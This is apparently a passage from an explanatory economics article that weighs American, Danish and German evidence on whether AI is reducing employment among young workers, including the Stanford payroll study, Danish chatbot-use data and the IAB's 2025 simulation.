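The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet are among the economists who have examined this explanation. Other critics point to remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners, and to the education that the pandemic disrupted. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the Stanford team tests these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while holding other characteristics constant. The ranges here follow from the published standard errors:

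| Held constant | Gap for ages 22 to 25 | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make little difference in this test, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction jobs, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how expensive credit affected software companies and other office employers. A stronger reply to the critics is that the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

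Education is a more serious problem. Holding the share of graduates constant halves the gap, from −18 to −9 points, and the range then includes zero. The Stanford team argues that this control may remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of written, formal knowledge that universities teach. The better estimate is −18 if the team is right, and −9 if young graduates had a hard time for other reasons, but the data can't show which is the case.

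The team also found that, among occupations in which fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, the most exposed lost young workers while the least exposed grew. The difference was visible up to age 30. Exposure made less difference in occupations that mostly employ graduates. This pattern resembles the IAB's possible warning sign in non-graduate occupations, and a crisis among graduates can't easily explain it.

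#### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, which could explain why there were fewer jobs for young developers. The Stanford team therefore repeated its analysis without computer occupations, which barely changed the estimate, and without technology firms, which made it only slightly smaller.

A related objection is that the trends began before ChatGPT. The relative position of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points or so of that fall reversed the pandemic boom and had already happened by November 2022. A simple return to normal should have ended there, but their position fell about 17 points further.

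This reply is good but incomplete, because a company that hired too many 23-year-olds in 2021 may still employ them and so may need unusually few beginners for several years. The gap in the payroll data lasted three and a half years, which is a long time for such an effect, but the boom was also unusually large.

A general slowdown in hiring could also create a gap by itself. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, whereas a warehouse worker may start at 18. If every employer stopped hiring for a year, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds would fall more in exposed jobs than in others. The Stanford team replies that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start at more similar ages.

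#### Payroll data and the national survey

The biggest weakness may be that ADP's customers are not typical employers. The sample contains too many large firms and people in exposed occupations. The Stanford team compared its results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations trailed that in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in the payroll data but by only 2.2 points in the survey. The survey estimate ranges from a shortfall of 5.5 points to a lead of 1.1 points.

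The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. In education, health and public administration, however, exposed occupations trailed by 7.4 points in the payroll data but were ahead by 24.5 points in the survey. One possible reason for this difference is that the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which affects the survey's 2024 totals. A simple count of respondents, which avoids that change, gives an overall gap of 4.7 points.

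So AI may have reduced hiring in American offices while having little effect on young workers' employment nationwide. The Stanford team warns against applying the size of its estimate to the whole economy and does not claim to have measured a causal effect.

### Measuring AI use in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares Danish workers who use AI chatbots with workers in the same occupation who do not. A fall in demand for accounting, for example, affects both groups of accountants, so it largely cancels out. Exposure scores don't distinguish between these groups, because all accountants in a country have the same score however much they use AI.

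Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest round in late 2024. The researchers linked the answers to official records of each person's monthly pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

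About 43 percent of employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 21 percent allowed it and 6 percent banned it. Even where employers offered no encouragement, chatbot subscription or training, 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot at work. Where employers offered all three, 93 percent had used one, and 28 percent used one daily.

Comparing users with non-users can be misleading, because people who try new technology may be more successful anyway. Danish users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than non-users without such encouragement, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed after November 2022. If users' pay rises from 109 to 114 and non-users' from 100 to 105, both have gained 5, so the initial gap of 9 is not counted as an effect of AI.

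The estimated effects on pay and hours are close to zero, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The estimates are also near zero for people who use chatbots daily and for those who report saving more than an hour a day.

Humlum and Vestergaard's finding on young workers is the most relevant to the German debate. Early-career employment had also fallen in exposed Danish occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce hiring or early-career employment more than other workplaces. If using AI had caused the fall, it should have been larger where employers encouraged it.

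#### What a comparison of users can miss

AI could still reduce employment at firms that do not use it. For example, suppose two accounting firms have 100 employees and 100 clients each. One adopts AI, which allows each employee to serve 20 percent more clients. It wins nine clients from its competitor and now needs 91 people to serve 109 clients. The competitor needs 91 people for its remaining 91 clients. AI has reduced employment by 9 percent at both firms, but a comparison between them shows no effect.

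Such an exact balance would be a coincidence, and Humlum and Vestergaard have evidence against large effects of this kind. The 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20 percent of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and almost no workers who didn't use chatbots thought chatbots had affected their pay. Those checks are less useful for detecting effects on beginners, because beginners are a small part of each occupation.

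A firm that has not introduced AI might also postpone hiring because it expects to need fewer clerks next year. That would reduce the measured difference between users and non-users. The study's end date is another limitation, because by December 2024 most users did not use chatbots every day, and AI systems have become much more capable since.

Workers' answers help explain how AI can save people time without affecting employment. About 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. Others had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output or, for teachers, detecting AI-generated homework. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one, but too few had done so to raise users' average pay.

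Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 study in which Ivan Yotzov and colleagues examined firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Many of these firms had adopted generative AI, but managers perceived little effect on employment or productivity. Managers' impressions are weaker evidence than payroll records, since a manager may not notice that the firm hired two beginners instead of three.

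### Unemployment among American graduates

If young people cannot find jobs, unemployment should rise. Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment Among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. CESifo, a research network linked to the ifo Institute, published the paper in its series in September. The paper covers June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work and AI use may for the first time have been widespread enough to have a visible effect.

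Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without a degree. Older graduates are a useful comparison because they face a similar market for educated workers, and young people without a degree are useful because they are also trying to start their careers.

Official unemployment excludes people who have stopped looking for work. Wu therefore added those who said they wanted a job, which raised the rate among recent graduates by almost two percentage points. This broader rate still did not increase significantly in summer 2026. However, unemployment was somewhat linked to occupations suited to remote work, which fits one of the rival explanations for the payroll results.

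The absence of higher unemployment does not contradict the Stanford study. A graduate who wanted to become a developer but works in a café has a job, so she does not raise the unemployment rate. In the payroll data, she is missing from an exposed occupation and may appear in a less exposed one. About 57 percent of the 22- to 25-year-olds in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* worked in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022, which gives the change for the whole age group:

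0.57 × (−11) + 0.43 × 10 ≈ −2 percent

Even if the payroll figures are correct, most of the change for young Americans is in which jobs they do, which the unemployment rate measures poorly. The rate also comes from a survey that includes few recent graduates in any one month, so a small increase in their unemployment could go unnoticed.

### Call centres and the world total

A stable employment total can also hide a large decline in one occupation. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that call centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. It has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, which had not happened in any of the previous 62.

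If call centre workers made up 2 percent of a country's exposed jobs, and all its other exposed jobs grew by 2 percent, exposed employment would still grow by about 1.9 percent, so a comparison like the IAB's would barely show the loss of call centre jobs.

The loss is also harder to see when workers find other jobs, because total employment does not fall even if the new jobs are worse. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call centre workers who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent moved into better-paid work such as technical support and software.

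It is less certain that AI caused the decline. Before ChatGPT, call centre employment in these countries grew in step with other office work. Other office work has continued to grow since, so a general economic slump is an unlikely explanation. But Revelio builds its figures largely from online career profiles, which many call centre workers may not keep up to date.

The effects of AI on employment also differ widely between countries. The Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes many call centres, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). One possible reason is that AI helps people serve customers in other languages. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that easier translation could allow more work to move between countries. Firms might then replace American agents with Filipino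 agents who use AI, which would move jobs from the United States to the Philippines.

Jamaica's outsourcing industry lost a third of its jobs in two years and now employs about 40,000 people. In the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026), the industry association's president blames low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers rather than AI. An industry leader has reasons to play down a permanent threat, but a hurricane is also a plausible cause of job losses at call centres.

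### Why the German gap is smaller

The American payroll gap is many times larger than the one the IAB found, but less than half of the difference comes from exposed occupations:

| | More exposed | Less exposed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ages 22 to 25, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% | 21 points |
| Germany, ages 20 to 29, 2022 to 2025 | −3.8% | −2.6% | 1.2 points |
| Difference between the countries | 7.2 points | 12.6 points | 19.8 points |

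Nearly two thirds of the difference comes from less exposed occupations, where young Americans gained jobs and young Germans lost them. Germany's weak economy is a more plausible explanation for this than AI. It also makes the IAB's adjustment for economic conditions especially important.

Method explains much of the remaining difference between the American and German results. The IAB study covers a wider age group, and among Americans aged 26 to 30 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 4.8 points, compared with 17.9 for the younger group. Averaging the two gives about 11 points. If the gap in the national survey were again between a sixth and a third of the gap in the payroll data, 2 to 4 points would remain, which is close to the German 1.2. This is only a rough estimate because it combines different samples and periods. The 14 percent fall that the ifo Institute found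 among 20- to 24-year-olds also looks much closer to the original American figure than the IAB's result does.

Institutions probably explain less of the difference between countries than one might expect. Denmark's rules make hiring and firing about as easy as in the United States, and exposed occupations in both countries lost young workers. The near-zero Danish estimates come from comparing users with non-users, so differences in labour law can't explain them. Germany's apprenticeships are a more plausible institutional explanation. They bring many people into office jobs before the age of 22 and give firms a reason to keep those they have trained, so a hiring freeze would take longer to empty the youngest age group. None of these studies tests this directly.

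The fall in employment among young Danes in exposed occupations remains unexplained. It resembles the American pattern, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged AI use. Either something other than AI reduced hiring in these occupations, or AI affected firms whether or not they used it, for example because they expected to need fewer beginners. Both explanations are also possible in Germany, where the October study measured exposure to AI but not its use.

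## What "not yet" means

The dpa headline on the October study was that AI is "not yet" making employment shrink. ntv likewise reported that labour market data did not yet confirm people's fears. The phrase can carry three different claims:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | AI has not changed employment so far | A precise estimate close to zero |
| Hidden effect | AI has changed employment, but too little or too recently to measure | Signs in the groups and firms where an effect should appear first |
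| Coming effect | AI will change employment later | A forecast, with reasons |

Many readers will take "not yet" to mean that an effect is coming. "The train hasn't arrived yet" implies that a train is on its way, whereas "no train has arrived so far" could describe a disused station. German has the same two options. Dpa and ntv wrote *noch nicht* ("not yet"), while the IAB wrote *bisher* ("so far") in both the title and the first sentence of its release.

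The IAB did not predict job losses. Its vice-director, Melanie Arntz, called AI's development extremely dynamic and said researchers should keep watching it beyond 2025 as a further "possible" influence on employment.

The institute also did not claim that AI has had no effect. It reported that there had been no general slump in more exposed occupations, which leaves room for smaller losses. It came close to describing a hidden effect on workers in their twenties, since the association was growing and Oliver Schlenker thought AI had probably played a minor role.

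Other institutions used similar words for different claims. The IWH forecast that AI will change the labour market profoundly but will not displace workers en masse in the short term. The federal government was describing the evidence when it said in early 2026, according to heise online, that the American decline among young workers could not yet be confirmed for Germany. Such a statement is hard to refute, because a government can repeat it every year unless it says what would count as confirmation.

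### How old the data are

The October study covers 2022 to 2025, but the IAB did not give an exact reference day in its release. German employment statistics often use 30 June for annual comparisons. If the IAB did the same, its newest figures were fifteen and a half months old at publication, or nine and a half if it used 31 December. Because many apprenticeships end in summer, a June figure would miss most of what happened to young people who qualified in 2025.

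In mid-2025, most office workers who used AI had a chatbot draft text or answer questions, then decided what to do with the result. In late 2026, AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves and often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, which changes the choice for an employer deciding whether to hire a junior developer. The October results are therefore mainly evidence about chatbots and only weak evidence about agents.

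Employers' decisions also take time to reach the statistics. Suppose an insurer buys a system in early 2026 that can settle simple claims, tests it for a year, and then takes on 20 apprentices in September 2027 instead of the usual 30. If the employment figures include apprentices, the drop of ten appears in the 2027 figures, which researchers might publish in autumn 2028. If they exclude apprentices, the drop doesn't appear until the smaller group qualifies in 2030.

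Even then, a small effect may take years to become distinguishable from chance. The gap between young workers in more and less exposed occupations grew to 1.2 points over three years, or 0.4 points a year. If a gap had to reach 4 points to be statistically significant, this one would not get there until 2032 at the same rate. Until then, researchers could correctly report every autumn that they had found no significant difference, even though the gap was growing.

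### How firms use AI

In the IAB's 2025 survey, 24 percent of German establishments used generative AI. Friedrich and Kagerl report that 90 percent of these establishments used generally available tools, 16 percent had bought models and trained them further with their own data, and only 6 percent had developed their own. This means that about 4 percent of all establishments had specially trained models and just over 1 percent had developed their own. Fewer than half of the establishments using generative AI had spent any money on it in the previous financial year.

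Use also varied widely between industries:

| Industry | Used generative AI in 2025 | Planned to |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 59% | 12% |
| Finance and insurance | 50% | 13% |
| Manufacturing | 21% | 10% |
| Health care | 15% | 10% |
| Construction | 14% | 8% |

Manufacturing's use of generative AI was slightly below average, so it is a surprising place for AI's effects on young workers to appear first. But the average gives a workshop with five employees the same weight as a car plant. Of establishments with at least 200 employees, 48 percent used generative AI, compared with 21 percent of those with fewer than ten. The IAB's warning sign in manufacturing could still reflect AI use in the offices of large factories.

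Slow adoption does not explain why the German gap is smaller than the American one. Friedrich and Kagerl cite European Investment Bank figures that put AI adoption in Germany roughly level with the United States, ahead of France and Italy but behind Denmark and the Netherlands. However, these figures only measure how many firms use AI, and American firms may use it more intensively.

The 24 percent figure is probably already out of date. Friedrich and Kagerl expected AI use to keep spreading, and the IAB's November 2026 chart shows it nearly quadrupling since 2024.

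#### A large effect in a small average

Even a large change in some firms can barely show up in a national figure. Suppose there are a million workers, of whom 200,000 are in their twenties, and half of these young workers are in more exposed occupations. Of that half, 40 percent work in firms that use AI. A quarter of those 40 percent are at companies that have reorganised their work around AI, and these companies now employ 12 percent fewer young people in exposed jobs. The 40 percent comes from the IAB's survey, and the other numbers are invented.

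| Group | Workers | Jobs lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed, at firms that reorganised | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12% |
| Young, exposed, at all firms that use AI | 40,000 | 1,200 | 3% |
| Young, exposed, at all firms | 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% |
| All young workers | 200,000 | 1,200 | 0.6% |
| All workers | 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 0.12% |

The same 1,200 jobs are a severe cut for the first group of firms but too small to see in total employment. If every firm that uses AI reorganised in the same way, the loss among young workers in exposed occupations would rise from 1.2 to 4.8 percent, even without further improvements in AI.

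A small average does not always hide a large effect. The first firms to reorganise may be those with the most work that AI can do, in which case later ones would cut fewer jobs. The same average could come from a large effect in a few firms or a tiny effect in many.

### The IAB's simulation of the next 15 years

The institute's best-known figures about the future come from a different kind of research, a simulation of how AI could change the German economy over 15 years (Zika, Hassemer and colleagues, 2025, in *Künstliche Intelligenz*). The researchers came from the IAB, the Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training and the research company GWS.

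The researchers ran a model of the economy twice. Their reference scenario continues existing trends, including an ageing population and ordinary digitalisation. Their AI scenario adds assumptions about how AI spreads and what it does. Everything else in the model stays the same, so any difference between the results comes from those assumptions.

Of 63 industries, the team expected significant AI use in 43 and sorted them by how fast AI would spread. It then set the largest possible effects after 15 years:

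| Spread of AI | Industries | Gain in labour productivity | Savings on supplies | Additional demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast | 11 | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| Fast | 12 | 15% | 11.3% | 18.8% |
| Moderate | 13 | 10% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Slow | 7 | 5% | 3.8% | 6.3% |

Not every effect applies to every industry. Farming, for example, gets no additional demand from AI. The team also assumed that Germany would invest almost €200 billion in data centres for AI, that firms would pay for software and training, and that imports would become cheaper because other countries use AI too.

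Under these assumptions, the economy grows by an average of 0.8 percentage points more per year than in the reference scenario. After 15 years, annual output is 11.3 percent higher, and the additional output over the whole period adds up to €4.5 trillion. Employment hardly differs in the end, but many jobs change:

| After | Jobs gained | Jobs lost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100,000 | 50,000 | +50,000 |
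| 5 years | About 365,000 | About 465,000 | Almost −100,000 |
| 15 years | 790,000 | 790,000 | About 0 |

The gains and losses for the fifth year can be calculated from the published total of 830,000 and balance. In the tenth year, employment is still about 80,000 below the reference scenario. It recovers mainly because firms develop new products and services that use AI.

A job counts as "lost" if it exists in the reference scenario but not in the AI scenario. For example, if an insurer would have created a post in 2035 but does not because of AI, that post counts as lost even though nobody ever held it. The figure of 790,000 is therefore not a forecast of dismissals.

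After 15 years in the simulation, IT and information services employ about 110,000 more people than in the reference scenario, while business services, which include call centres and secretarial work, employ about 120,000 fewer. In the long run, demand falls most for experts, who typically need a university degree. The October study's possible warning sign was in occupations that do not require one. Both could be right because they concern different periods, but the contrast is a reason not to use the simulation to judge who is affected now.

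#### Simulation and measurement

In the October study, the IAB compared how many people actually worked in different occupations, and new employment records could change its result. In the simulation, the number of jobs follows from the team's assumptions about productivity and demand. Citing both as evidence that AI is no job killer therefore treats an assumption as a second observation.

Zika and colleagues describe their work as a what-if analysis meant to estimate possible orders of magnitude. They say history guided their assumptions. Earlier technologies rarely replaced all the work they could have, and total employment often grew. If AI departs from that pattern, a simulation based on it will not predict the change.

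The result that employment stays level is also fragile, because it is a small difference between two large effects. The team's assumptions raise productivity in the whole economy by about 10 percent over 15 years. A simple calculation with today's 45.8 million workers shows what this means for different increases in output, if working hours stay the same:

| Increase in output | Workers needed | Change |
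|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.8 million | 0 |
| 9% | 45.4 million | −0.4 million |
| 0% | 41.6 million | −4.2 million |

If output grows by one percentage point less than productivity, the economy needs about 400,000 fewer workers. Zika and colleagues warn that the effect on jobs would be much more negative if German firms failed to develop new AI products or fell behind foreign competitors.

#### Whether the simulation understates job losses

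AI and its use may advance faster than the IAB team assumed. Even for the industries where AI spreads fastest, the team assumed a productivity gain of at most 20 percent over 15 years, or only 1.2 percent a year. In the American customer support study, an AI assistant from the early 2020s raised output by 14 percent, more than two thirds of the 20 percent maximum, though only in one kind of job.

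The team also expected upheavals on the scale it modelled to start showing only in ten years, because firms need time to invest and reorganise, as they did with electricity. Yet it cites a survey in which the share of German firms using AI rose from 13 percent in 2023 to 27 percent a year later. Firms also expect larger job cuts than the simulation does. Their answers to the ifo Institute's 2025 survey imply a loss of roughly 2 percent of all jobs within five years, compared with about 1 percent, or 465,000 jobs, in the simulation.

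The simulation may also understate how hard the change would be for workers. The team did not model AI's effects on individual occupations and expects that including them would make the upheaval larger. A call centre agent, for example, cannot simply take one of the new jobs in IT. The model does not divide workers by age either, so people starting their careers could lose many jobs even if the total is correct.

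However, Germany is running short of workers. In the reference scenario, employment falls by 0.9 million between 2023 and 2040, mainly because of ageing. If a hospital cannot find enough administrative staff, AI may do work that would otherwise remain undone, and the number of jobs could fall without anyone losing one. Firms may also gain less from AI than the team assumed. The IWH cites research in which the economist Daron Acemoglu predicts only moderate productivity gains, and Danish workers' pay and hours had hardly changed by the end of 2024.

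The study is more likely to understate how quickly AI will affect employment than how much it will change the final number of jobs. Both AI and its use have advanced quickly since the team chose its assumptions, but faster progress would also make products cheaper and could raise demand by an unknown amount.

### The German labour market since October

Figures published since the study show a weak labour market but do not show that AI is the reason. *Arbeitsmarkt im Oktober 2026* (2026), the monthly press release of the Federal Employment Agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit), reports that 45.77 million people were in work in September, a seasonally adjusted fall of 3,000 from August.

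In November, 2.936 million people were unemployed, 51,000 more than a year earlier, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Arbeitsmarkt im November 2026* (2026). That was 19,000 fewer than in October, but unemployment usually falls in autumn. Bentzien reported for Dow Jones that the seasonally adjusted number rose by 9,000, somewhat more than expected (*Deutsche Arbeitslosenzahl steigt im November um 9.000*, 2026). The headline of *Arbeitslosigkeit halbwegs stabil* (2026), from a financial news site, is that unemployment is fairly stable but employment is falling markedly.

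Ageing can explain only part of this. According to INSM's *IAB: Demografie bremst Wirtschaft aus*, the IAB forecast in autumn 2025 that employment would fall by 18,000 in 2026 because the supply of workers was reaching its limit, and that unemployment would barely change. Unemployment has instead risen, which suggests that firms also want fewer workers.

Daniel Terzenbach, a member of the agency's executive board, said in November that a slight economic recovery was not reviving the labour market. This could be an early sign that AI lets firms grow without hiring, or it could be the usual delay between a rise in output and a rise in employment. A company whose staff are busy only 90 percent of the time can handle 11 percent more orders before it needs anyone new. Firms can also restore the hours of staff on short-time work, which covered about 98,000 employees for economic reasons in August,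 66,000 fewer than a year earlier. A few months of growth without new jobs would therefore be normal, but two years would be unusual.

The newest evidence on employers' plans also points mainly to weak demand. In the December survey by the ifo Institute and Stepstone, few of the managers who were not hiring career entrants gave AI as a reason.

These monthly totals do not separate occupations by their exposure to AI, so they cannot update the October result. They would also be a poor way to detect job losses from AI. In the simulation, AI lowers employment by almost 100,000 in the fifth year, or 0.2 percent of today's total. The weak economy or a change in immigration could easily hide a loss of that size.

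### What would end "not yet"

The clearest sign would be a youth gap that kept growing while the economy recovered. For example, factories might be hiring again in 2027, and young people's employment might rise by 3 percent in less exposed occupations but fall by 2 percent in more exposed ones. The IAB would have to keep the same exposure scores and cutoff for a fair comparison.

A difference between firms would be even more convincing. The IAB surveys about 15,000 establishments a year, has asked them about generative AI since 2025, and can draw on employment records. It could therefore check whether, among establishments that were similar in 2022, those that adopted AI later hired fewer beginners than the others. The Danish researchers found no such difference up to 2024. If one appeared in Germany and was larger where establishments used AI more, it would be strong evidence of a hidden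 effect. AI would become a less likely explanation for the youth gap if even the heaviest users showed no difference.

For workers of all ages, employment has grown faster in the more exposed occupations since 2022. The sign to look for is a shrinking of that lead, which would matter well before it turned into a deficit. A decline among people in their early thirties would be harder to interpret, because someone no firm hired at 27 in 2025 would still be missing from the figures at 31 in 2029, even if AI had done no further damage.

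Rising output in industries that employ fewer and fewer young clerks would also suggest that AI, rather than weak demand, was the cause of the decline, as long as unfilled training places stayed rare.

If instead AI use kept spreading, the economy recovered and the youth gap closed, the small association in the October study would look like a result of the slump or of chance. If the delay is the same as this year, the IAB could publish figures for 2026 in autumn 2027. They would be the first to cover a year in which AI agents were widely used.
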